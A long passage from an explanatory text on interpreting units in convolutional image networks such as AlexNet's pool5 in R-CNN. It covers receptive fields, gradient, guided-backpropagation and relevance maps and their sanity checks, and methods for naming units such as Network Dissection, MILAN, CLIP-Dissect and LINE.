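| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1 |

Each number is the sum of up to three neighbours in the row above. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so after four layers the central pixel has 19 × 19 = 361 paths and a corner pixel has 1.

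Dividing each row by its total turns it into the probability distribution of a sum of n independent random steps, one per layer. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian bell curve as n grows. For kernels k positions wide, each step has a variance of (k² − 1) / 12, so the standard deviation after n layers is

σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

The effective field therefore grows with √n, while the theoretical field, which is 1 + n(k − 1) pixels wide, grows linearly with n. Going from 10 to 40 layers of 3-wide kernels widens the theoretical field from 21 pixels to 81 but only doubles σ, from 2.6 pixels to 5.2. The effective field's share of the theoretical field shrinks as 1/√n.

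Luo and colleagues extend the result to random weights, where the gradients average zero but their variance spreads in the same way. For rectification, they have to assume that the zeros it produces are independent of the weights, which is only an approximation. Their experimental results were still close to the theory. On a logarithmic scale, the effective field's size grew with a slope of 0.56 (0.5 in theory), and its share of the theoretical field fell with a slope of −0.43 (−0.5 in theory).

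We can roughly estimate the variance for AlexNet by treating every filter as uniform and max pooling as averaging. Each layer then adds (k² − 1) / 12 times the square of its input spacing. For pool5 the total is 874, so σ is about 30 pixels. One standard deviation on either side of the centre covers 59 pixels, and two cover 118. Zhou and colleagues measured 70 to 72 pixels, which is between these values. The agreement can only be loose, because occlusion and gradients measure different things. Still, it suggests that much of the shrinkage comes from the architecture, as do the similar sizes in the scene and ImageNet networks. However, architecture can't explain why some pool5 units have much larger measured fields than others, because all 256 units share it.

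Training also changes the size of the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide to label the pixels of street scenes. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to nearly 150 afterwards.

### Following the activation backwards

The gradient is also useful for a single photograph. After the forward pass, one sets the signal to 1 at the chosen unit and position and to 0 everywhere else in the layer, then runs back-propagation down to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for class scores, but the method works for any unit. It approximates the activation f near the given image by a weighted sum of the pixels I:

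f(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂f/∂I

A small change to a pixel with a large weight would alter the activation a lot. Each pixel has three weights, one per colour, and Simonyan and colleagues display the largest absolute value. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass, while occlusion takes 5,329 forward passes.

Gradient maps tend to look noisy. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, of Zeiler and Fergus gives much clearer pictures. It keeps one activation, sets all the others in the layer to zero, and reverses the network's steps. To undo max pooling, it puts each value back at the position that supplied the maximum in the forward pass. The forward pass must record these positions, called switches. The deconvnet then rectifies the result, applies the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, and continues with the layer below.

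Simonyan and colleagues noticed that back-propagation uses the same flipped filters and the same switches, so the two methods differ only at the rectification step. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined them into guided backpropagation. If y is the number that went into the rectification on the forward pass and R is the signal that arrives from the layer above, the rules are:

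- **Gradient:** pass R down if y is positive, otherwise pass 0.
- **Deconvnet:** pass R down if R is positive, otherwise pass 0.
- **Guided backpropagation:** pass R down if both are positive, otherwise pass 0.

| y | R | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a lower unit was active and reduced the activation of the unit under study. The gradient keeps this negative influence, but the other two methods drop it. In the third row, the lower unit was inactive for this image, so it contributed nothing, but the deconvnet still passes the signal through it. Guided backpropagation keeps only paths through lower units that were active and raised the activation.

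Springenberg and colleagues' network used larger strides instead of pooling, so it had no switches. Without them, the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures for the higher layers. Their new method, guided backpropagation, worked equally well with and without switches, and its pictures were sharper than those from the deconvnet or plain backpropagation.

### Maps that redraw the photograph

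The sharpness of guided backpropagation's maps turned out to be a reason to distrust them. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method approximately reproduces the input image in a small network with random weights, whichever output it starts from. Such a network has learned nothing, so its map ought to look like noise.

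The proof depends on which filters respond to a patch. A random filter gives a positive sum when its weights happen to resemble the patch slightly, so the average of all the filters that respond looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation adds these filters together with only positive factors, which recovers the patch. The gradient adds the same filters with positive and negative factors, which cancel out and leave noise. The deconvnet also gives noise in the simplest network, but with max pooling it recovers much of the image, because the switches mostly point to filters that responded. Not many filters are needed because they are small. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1.

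Nie and colleagues found similar behaviour in a trained VGG-16. They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvnet and guided maps stayed almost the same. But the trained filters removed some patches, mainly in the background, so they call the result partial image recovery.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested more methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and comparing the maps before and after. The gradient maps changed, as they should, but the guided maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after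 several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values no longer agreed with the original map. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and found that the guided maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images had distorted the test. If a photograph contains a single centred object, the correct map and a random network's map may both highlight it. They therefore built tasks in which they knew the right pixels. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both halves in the random one.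 Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the sanity checks gave no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original finding, since all the methods it tested that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) examines the order in which the layers are randomized, which is also in dispute.

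These results are compatible if a guided map can be right about the location and wrong about the detail. Trained filters block the patches that don't matter, so the espresso remains and the baboon disappears. Within the patches that remain, the method copies the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus found that a unit's activation fell sharply when their grey square covered the area shown in its deconvnet picture, which supports the claim about location. So a crisp eye in such a picture is good evidence that the unit responds to something near the eye, but poor evidence that it responds to the eyelashes.

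Most of these experiments test explanations of class scores, so they apply only partly to a pool5 unit. Nie and colleagues argue that guided maps in trained networks are insensitive to class because of the first fully connected layer, which comes after the last pooling layer. Two pool5 units may therefore still have different guided maps. Randomizing the weights above pool5 also can't change a pool5 unit's map, so a sanity check for that unit has to start at conv5 and work down.

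### Relevance for a single unit

The gradient describes what small changes would do. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the activation itself among the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives the general scheme. If unit j has relevance R_j, and q_ij measures how much the lower unit i contributed to activating it, then i receives

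R_i←j = R_j × q_ij / (sum of q over all inputs of j)

and the relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from all the units above. For example, if a unit has an activation of 12 and three lower units contributed to it in the proportions 3 : 2 : 1, they receive 6, 4 and 2. Max pooling sends all the relevance to the position that supplied the maximum. In the simplest case, the total is still 12 when it reaches the pixels.

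Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues adapted this to single units in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) blocks every other channel in the unit's layer during the backward pass, so relevance reaches the pixels only through the chosen unit. For simplicity, they assume that each channel represents one concept. One R-CNN unit violates that assumption because it responds to both dog faces and dot arrays, but the unit's map for any one image can still be correct.

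The meaning of a CRP map depends on where the relevance starts. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which applies CRP to a network that reads genetic sequences, distinguishes two starting points. Relevance that starts at one of the network's outputs shows which inputs contribute to that output through the unit. Relevance that starts at the unit's own activation shows what the unit detects, regardless of how later layers use it, so only this second kind of map can help to name the unit. In a photograph of a bus beside a shop, a map for a text unit that starts at the class "bus" might mark only the lettering on the bus, while a map that starts at the unit could also mark the shop sign. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first passes relevance down from the output to find the few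 units that matter, then starts again from each of them with a relevance of 1.

CRP also comes with a different way to choose the top images, called relevance maximization. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) describes it as finding the images in which a concept contributed most to the prediction. An image that activates a unit strongly may be missing from this selection if later layers don't use that activation. The selection is therefore useful for explaining decisions but less suitable for finding everything a unit responds to. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *concept relevance propagation* page, researchers there applied CRP to object detectors and found concepts focused on the background instead of the object.

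Relevance maps have some of the same weaknesses as other backward maps. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, in networks with rectification and no biases, one common form of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. This multiplication makes structure from the photograph appear in the map. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still show the structure of a bird after the weights in several blocks of the network are replaced with random ones.

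### Scoring the maps

Recent benchmarks score attribution maps against photographs in which people have marked the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object's box. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) used this test to compare 13 methods on 8 networks. The boxes are large enough that a random point would score a hit 61% of the time, so a score of 65% would be barely better than chance. The results depended heavily on the architecture, so a method validated on one network may not work on another.

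The benchmark therefore relies mainly on an energy-based version, which measures the share of the map's total that falls inside the object's exact outline. These scores also need to be compared with chance. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a random map scores between 0.019 and 0.047 on three sets of images with small targets, so a score of 0.3 would be excellent there but unimpressive for an object that fills a third of the photograph.

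The two scores can rank methods differently. *READ* (2026) tests attribution for video networks on 300 clips with 4,645 annotated frames. MambaLRP, a relevance method, put its highest value inside the object's box more often, but the paper's own method put a larger share of its total there. Because marked objects tend to be near the centre of the image, the comparison includes control maps that ignore the video's content.

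These scores have a more basic problem for a single unit, because they assume that the unit responds to the marked object when we are still trying to find out what it responds to. A correct map for a grass unit would fail the pointing game on every photograph of a dog on a lawn if the dog is the marked object. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) similarly argues that agreement with an object mask doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the object.

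Tests that change the image avoid this problem. *Does Explainability Transfer?* also scores how well the values in a map agree with the changes in output from modifying the corresponding features. To apply this to a unit, one can cover the pixels with the highest values in the map and compare the drop in activation with the drop from covering the same number of random pixels nearby. If the two drops are about equal, the map does not highlight the right pixels. This test has the same weaknesses as occlusion.

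### Choosing a method and recognising its failures

Occlusion gives the most direct evidence because it measures the activation itself, but it is slow. Mapping 24 top regions for each of pool5's 256 units takes about 33 million forward passes, or two and a half days at the speed of R-CNN. Moving the square 11 pixels at a time instead of 3 reduces the number of positions per region from 5,329 to 400. A sensible compromise is to compute a gradient or relevance map for every region and use occlusion only for the units whose names depend on the result.

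An occluder can itself activate the unit. A square of random pixels resembles a fine texture, so it could well activate a unit that responds to dot arrays. A rise in activation when the square covers something blank, such as sky, is a sign of this. Repeating the test with a grey or blurred square helps, since a region that really drives the response should appear in all the maps.

The square may also be too small. If a unit responds to grass throughout a receptive field 70 pixels wide, an 11-pixel square hides only 2.5% of that field, and the map will be faint everywhere despite a high activation. A larger square should reduce the activation much more.

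When a gradient map fails, it usually shows scattered specks that change when one adds slight noise to the photograph. SmoothGrad, one of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, reduces these specks by averaging the maps of many noisy copies. Failures of deconvnet and guided maps are harder to see, because a wrong map looks as convincing as a right one. A simple check is to compute the map of a different unit at the same position. If both maps show the same dog in the same detail, the detail comes from the photograph. A stricter check, also worth doing for relevance maps, is to give conv5 and the layers below it random weights.

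Redundant cues can make several methods fail at once. Suppose a photograph contains two red blobs, and among the nine conv5 positions in a pooling block, one gives 12 for the first blob and another gives 11 for the second. Covering the first blob lowers the pooled activation only to 11, and covering the second leaves it at 12. The occlusion map is therefore almost empty, even though covering both blobs together would reduce the activation to zero. The gradient and LRP follow the maximum, so they mark the first blob and miss the second. A high activation with an almost empty occlusion map is a warning sign of redundant cues.

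The remedy is to remove regions cumulatively. Zhou and colleagues did this for scene categories. They divided a photograph into segments and repeatedly deleted the one whose removal lowered the score least, until the network got the scene wrong. When they used hand-marked objects as the segments, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. For a unit, one could stop when the activation falls below half its original value. In the photograph with two red blobs, this would delete the weaker blob without lowering the activation and keep the stronger one. Repeating the procedure with the stronger blob deleted from the start would reveal the weaker one.

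## Giving the unit a name

Girshick and colleagues described the units in their figures themselves. That works for 26 units but is slow for all 256. An author who hopes to find object detectors may also be too quick to see them. Later researchers asked strangers to name the units, compared the units with photographs whose pixels were already labeled, or used models trained on images and text to describe them.

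### Asking people

Zhou and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to name the units of their scene and ImageNet networks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, each cut down to the part that drove the response. The task had three steps:

1. Write down the theme the images share, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
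2. Mark the images that do not fit the theme.
3. Put the theme in one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces (such as road or grass), object parts, objects, or scenes.

Workers used their own words, since a fixed list might have kept them from reporting something unexpected. To catch careless answers, Zhou and colleagues included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could submit the task only after marking these as exceptions.

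Zhou and colleagues analysed only units with a precision above 75%, so at least 46 of the 60 images had to fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer passed, which left roughly 100 of pool5's 256 units without a reliable name.

Some of the units that failed may have had two clear themes. If a unit's top images were 36 dog faces and 24 dot arrays, the best single theme, dog faces, would fit 60% of them and the unit would fail. With 48 dog faces and 12 dot arrays, it would pass as a dog unit with a precision of 80%, and the dot arrays would count as mistakes.

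In the scene network's pool5, 15 units detect buildings, nine detect people and six detect lamps. Each lamp unit responds to a particular type of lamp, so the name "lamp" is correct but incomplete. The people units also differ, preferring people at different sizes or doing different things. In the ImageNet network, 15 units detect dogs and several more detect parts of dogs, which is unsurprising because many of ImageNet's categories are animals.

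The other 115 units in the scene network's pool5 do not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete, or that these units represent scenes by their textures or parts. The workers may also have failed to name many of them, since about 100 units should fall below the 75% cut.

To find out why some objects get more units than others, Zhou and colleagues used SUN, a database with 8,220 scene photographs in which every object has a label. They matched the workers' words to SUN's categories by hand. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in the photographs. They then identified the most useful object for recognising each kind of scene, and counted how many kinds of scene each object was best for. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units. Squaring the correlations shows that frequency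 accounts for 29% of the variation in the number of units and usefulness for 71%. Walls, for example, are common, but a bed is much more useful for distinguishing a bedroom from an office.

The second correlation is also some evidence that the names are right. The workers had no information about which objects help to tell scenes apart, and careless or arbitrary names probably would not have produced such a close match.

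People can still miss what the images share, especially if they think in terms of objects. Two dark eyes and a dark nose on pale fur form a small dot array, so the R-CNN unit for dog faces and dot arrays may respond to a single pattern that a worker would describe as two unrelated things. Other patterns are easy to see, but there is no single word for them. Girshick and colleagues described one as "triangular structures with windows", but another person might have written "roofs" or "houses".

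### Comparing the unit with labelled pixels

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, Network Dissection, that needs no new annotators for each network. It uses the Broden collection, which combines five sets of already labelled photographs, with labels mostly for individual pixels. The labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but the paper gives a total of 1,197 classes, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

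The algorithm treats the unit as if its job were to outline a concept:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
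5. Compute the IoU of the marked pixels with the pixels of every labelled concept, over the whole collection.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

AlexNet's conv5 has 169 positions per image, and a unit marks 0.5% of them on average, or about 0.8 per image. It marks several positions in some images and none in most.

If M is the set of pixels the unit marks in an image and L is the set of pixels with the concept's label, the score is

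IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where both sums run over the images. Here is an invented collection of three images, each 10 × 10 pixels, for the concept "dog". In the first image, the unit marks rows 0 to 3 of columns 0 to 3, and the dog fills rows 2 to 5 of columns 2 to 6. They share a 2 × 2 block.

| Image | Marked by the unit | Labelled "dog" | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 32 |
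| 2 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 48 | 4 | 100 |

The IoU in the first image alone is 4/32, or 0.125. Over the collection it falls to 4/100, or 0.04, because the unit misses the dog in the second image entirely and responds to something else in the third. The unit therefore narrowly fails to qualify for the name "dog". The third image counts only if it contains some other labelled object, such as a cat, because the sums leave out images that have no labels from the concept's category.

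An IoU of 0.04 is very little overlap. Two areas of equal size reach it when each shares about 8% of its pixels with the other. For example, two squares of 100 × 100 pixels exceed it when one is shifted sideways from the other by 92 pixels, since they share 800 of the 19,200 pixels they cover.

The cutoff is low partly because of the threshold. If a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never pass. Every pixel has one of 11 colour labels, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average, and a unit that marked only pixels of such a colour would score about 0.055. A score of 0.05 may therefore be excellent for a colour but poor for a small object.

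Although the cutoff is low, most of the names depend on something particular to the individual units. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 conv5 units of a scene-trained AlexNet with random mixtures of those units, which together carry the same information, the number of different concepts that the method found fell by 80%. The remaining fifth suggests that some names are easy to get even for random mixtures. They also report that other cutoffs change the number of named units but not the ranking of networks.

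Raters then judged whether the names fit. Each rater saw 15 images with highlighted patches and a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. The phrase came from either Network Dissection or an earlier human annotator, and the raters did not know which.

| Phrases for | Human annotators, share of yes votes | Network Dissection, share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| All conv1 units tested | 82% | 37% |
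| All conv5 units tested | 91% | 71% |
| Texture units in conv5 | 96% | 39% |
| Object units in conv5 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene units in conv5 | 81% | 86% |

The comparison favours the human phrases because it includes only units for which raters had already approved the human phrase (194 of the 256 units in conv5). Even so, 39% for textures is a poor result, and it matters for pool5 because some units there respond to dot arrays and reflections.

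Network Dissection can't name a concept that isn't labeled in Broden. A unit for specular reflections would score badly if nobody had outlined the highlights on shiny surfaces, or it might get the name of a material that often shines. For one conv4 unit, the algorithm chose the label "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit a picture of a crosswalk, but only the second would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to a stack of shelves. The method also keeps only the best label, so a unit that responds to both dog faces and dot arrays would be named for only one of them.

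These restrictions probably help explain why it finds fewer object units than people do. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba count 81 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, whereas the Mechanical Turk study reports 141. The two studies may have used different trained networks, so the exact difference means little.

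### Writing a caption for the top regions

MILAN generates a description word by word instead of choosing one from a fixed list. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected about 60,000 human descriptions of some 20,000 units in seven networks. Three people described each unit after seeing the 15 images that activated it most, with the responding areas highlighted. The researchers then trained a captioning model on these descriptions. Given the 15 top images E of a new unit, the model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give them the description d.

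The most probable description tends to be vague, because vague phrases fit almost everything. MILAN therefore also estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any unit at all, and picks the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

with λ = 0.2. Suppose people would write "animals" for a certain set of images with probability 0.2 and "dog faces" with probability 0.1. If "animals" has a probability of 0.1 over all units and "dog faces" only 0.001, the scores are −1.15 and −0.92, and "dog faces" wins. With λ = 1, the correction would be too strong. It would penalise common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions would stop being fluent.

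To test MILAN on AlexNet, the researchers trained it without the descriptions of that network's units. They then compared its descriptions with the human-written ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are with the help of a language model. MILAN scored 0.38 on the ImageNet-trained AlexNet and 0.37 on the scene-trained one, while Network Dissection scored 0.24 and 0.21. Part of this lead may come from style, since MILAN learned to write phrases like the annotators' and Network Dissection gives single concepts.

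In one failure, MILAN described unit 239 in AlexNet's conv5 as "noodle dishes", while people described it as responding to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". For a unit in another network that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN left out the cupcakes. It also sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the highlighted area. For example, it produced "athletes" for a unit that responds to the crowd.

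MILAN is likely to miss whatever its annotators tended to overlook, because it learned from their descriptions. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) also note in *CoSy* that MILAN's dependence on one set of annotations limits its use on other tasks. For a network that processes X-ray images, for example, MILAN would probably need new descriptions from people who can read X-rays.

### Matching units to words with CLIP

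CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for a picture and its own caption. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use it to name units in three steps:

1. Compute how well every word in a list fits every image in a collection. The standard list contains the 20,000 most common English words.
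2. Record the unit's activation for every image, averaged over all positions.
3. Choose the word whose fit across the images best matches the unit's activations.

The images need no labels, and anyone can extend the list by adding words. Labelling every unit in five layers of a 50-layer ResNet took under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over 4 hours for Network Dissection.

The measure of similarity in the third step matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the ResNet's output units, whose correct names are the 1,000 ImageNet categories. When they used those categories as the word list, an ordinary measure (cosine similarity) found the right name for 16% of the units, and their own measure found it for 95%. For a word t, theirs is

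score(t) = Σ log(1 + m(x)(p(t | x) − 1)) − log p(t)

Here p(t | x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image x, and p(t) is how well the word fits the top images of the layer's units in general. The weight m(x) is how firmly the image belongs among the unit's top images. It falls from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. A word therefore has to fit most of the top 100 images, but a few exceptions don't rule it out. For example, if CLIP gives the word a probability of only 0.001 for the hundredth image, that image multiplies the word's total probability by 0.031 instead of 0.001.

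Output units are an easy test because training assigned each a category. Oikarinen and Weng judged the description a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. They also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on output units of a scene network, giving both methods the Broden labels. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of these units correctly and Network Dissection named 44%, even though only Network Dissection used the labelled pixels.

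CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name something that none of the images show. Using an image collection without birds, it correctly identified the output units for two species of heron. The top images for those units included dolphins and dinosaurs, and a person looking at them would hardly have thought of herons.

The method has trouble with small patterns in an image because it averages over positions and CLIP evaluates the whole image. For a unit that responds to reflections on cars, bottles and spoons, CLIP would probably recognise the objects more readily than the reflections. The method also chooses names from a list of single words, so it can't name a unit "triangular structures with windows". Specialised images, such as those in astronomy, are difficult too, since CLIP has limited knowledge of them.

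### The strongest recent methods

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared five methods for naming units, using 100 random units in each of two networks, a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. Mechanical Turk workers marked which of 90 images per unit contained the named thing. From these answers, the researchers estimated how strongly the thing's presence correlated with the unit's activation over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

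*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) instead used the benchmark of Kopf and colleagues, which generates pictures of what the unit's name describes. The AUC score is the probability that one of these pictures activates the unit more than a control picture does, so chance is 0.5. *LINE* tested 100 units in each of six networks.

| Method | How it finds the name | Correlation with workers' answers | AUC on generated pictures |
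|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts from a list to the unit's whole range of activations | 0.19 | not tested |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches words to images with CLIP | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| MAIA | Lets a language model run its own experiments on the unit | 0.12 | not tested |
| INVERT | Searches the labels of a dataset | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions crops of top images and summarises the captions | 0.12 | 0.76 |
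| LINE | Proposes names and tests them on generated pictures | not tested | 0.95 |

The correlations are low even for the best method. One reason is worker error, which the researchers estimate affects about 13% of answers. Another is that most methods concentrate on the top images, so their names don't describe weaker responses well. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Linear Explanations did best, even though they restricted it to one concept per unit. They were surprised that the two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Members of the same group had developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

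LINE names a unit in a loop that starts with ten ImageNet categories, five of which activate the unit strongly. In each round, a language model takes the names and their scores and proposes a new name. An image generator then makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the new name's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general name based on the three highest-scoring names. For one unit, the loop went from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". About a quarter of the final names were not in the starting list.

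The AUC of 0.95 somewhat overstates LINE's performance, because LINE and the benchmark use the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's score fell but stayed above those of the other methods. On a correlation measure that uses no generated images, LINE scored 0.047, only slightly above Describe-and-Dissect's 0.041. LINE also can't name concepts the generator can't draw, and it failed on abstract proposals such as "weighted axis". If a unit responds to two unrelated things, the loop may follow the first one it finds and miss the other.

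Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, sort such a unit's top patches into clusters and name each cluster separately. They then generate pictures for every name and measure how often these activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one unit, pictures for "curly dense coat" succeeded 98% of the time and those for "small round beards" only 26%, so the second name was probably wrong. The average success rate was 73%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. It rose to 86% after Ji and colleagues discarded names with below-average rates, but 73% is the fairer figure for comparison. The method skips units whose strongest activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones, so it leaves the hardest cases unnamed.

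It is unclear whether these methods should be given whole images or only the regions that activate the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame cropping for the low scores of Describe-and-Dissect, which produced names as broad as "various perched creatures", and they question whether crops are suitable for naming units at all. People did well with cropped regions in the Mechanical Turk study, so the problem may be how captioning models handle crops.

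The main results for these recent methods come from late layers of ResNets and vision transformers, where units tend to match whole objects. These results may not hold for AlexNet's pool5. A layer of 256 units is small enough for people to annotate. The MILAN annotations already include three descriptions for each of 1,152 convolutional units in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, so they are a good place to start before running any automatic method.

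## Telling a concept unit from a texture or part unit

A name can fit all of a unit's top regions without describing what the unit responds to. Photographs of people also contain skin, hair and shirt collars, so a unit that responds only to collars will have people in most of its top regions. Girshick and colleagues distinguish *concept units*, whose top regions share a nameable thing such as people or text, from *texture units*, whose top regions share a surface pattern or material property such as dot arrays or reflections. A collar unit fits neither description well because it responds to part of a thing.

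The R-CNN paper describes two units inconsistently. The caption of its main figure lists the second unit as a texture unit for dot arrays, but the text adds that it responds to dog faces. The caption gives "people" for the first unit, whereas the text mentions detectors for human faces. A face is a small part of a person, so these are different claims.

### Dog faces and dot arrays

A dog's eyes and nose may activate this unit simply as dark spots, but that is only a hypothesis. The unit may instead respond to dog faces and dot arrays as two separate patterns. Some images would help to decide between these explanations:

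| Image | Activation if the unit detects dark spots | Activation if it detects two separate patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's face with the eyes and nose retouched to match the fur | Low | Possibly still high, because of the ears and muzzle |
| Face of a black dog | Low | High |
| Drawn dots, moved further apart step by step | Highest when they are as far apart as the eyes and nose | Highest at some unrelated distance |

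The drawn dots are the best test because they can be checked against a numerical prediction. If the eyes and nose are about 25 pixels apart in the crops of the top-ranked dogs, the drawn dots should also activate the unit most when they are about 25 pixels apart. If the two patterns were unrelated, these spacings would match only by coincidence. The retouched face is weaker evidence, since a dog-face unit would also lose some activation without the eyes.

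If the hypothesis is right, "dark spots on a pale background" is a better name for the unit than "dog faces", however many of the top regions show dogs.

### People or faces

We can estimate how much of a person the "people" unit covers from the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, which is similar to R-CNN's. Receptive fields measured in that network average about 72 pixels wide. A field that wide covers 37% of each side of a warped 195-pixel proposal and 14% of its area.

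Suppose a proposal fits tightly around a standing person whose head takes up an eighth of the height. The rows of the pool5 grid then cover these parts:

| Row of the grid | Part of the proposal's height | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top edge to 27% | Head, shoulders and upper chest |
| 1 | 7% to 44% | Lower face to waist |
| 2 | 23% to 60% | Chest to upper thighs |
| 3 | 39% to 76% | Waist to knees |
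| 4 | 56% to 93% | Thighs to shins |
| 5 | 72% to bottom edge | Lower legs and feet |

No position's field covers the whole person. A person fits in the field only if the proposal is at least 2.7 times as tall as the person. In rows 2 and 3, the field doesn't reach the face.

R-CNN ranks proposals at one fixed position, so close-ups would rank highest for a face unit in row 2 or 3, and full-length figures would rank much lower. If full-length figures dominate the top regions at such a position, the unit more likely responds to clothing or the outline of the torso.

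Even in a close-up of a face, the face may not be what activates the "people" unit. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, networks that add up the evidence from small patches of a photograph without regard to their arrangement, and found that they recognise bridegrooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck. To see whether the "people" unit uses a similar cue, one could compare its activations for a swimmer's face and for a shirt and tie on a headless shop dummy.

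### Text

Text is hard to separate from texture because a page of small print is a texture by some definitions. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. They point out that many bottles side by side are a texture, although a single bottle is not. The same applies to a page full of letters and a single large letter.

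Several simpler patterns could produce the same top regions as text:

| Simpler pattern | Images with the pattern but no text | Text with little of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated strokes | Barcodes, combs, railings | One large letter |
| High contrast | Chessboards, bare branches against snow | Pale grey letters on white |
| Fine vertical edges | Corduroy, reeds | Text turned on its side |

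A unit that responds to railings as strongly as to shop signs is not a text unit. If a unit responds strongly to text turned on its side, it is not a simple detector of vertical edges. A weak response would prove little, because photographs rarely show sideways text and the network may never have learned to recognise it.

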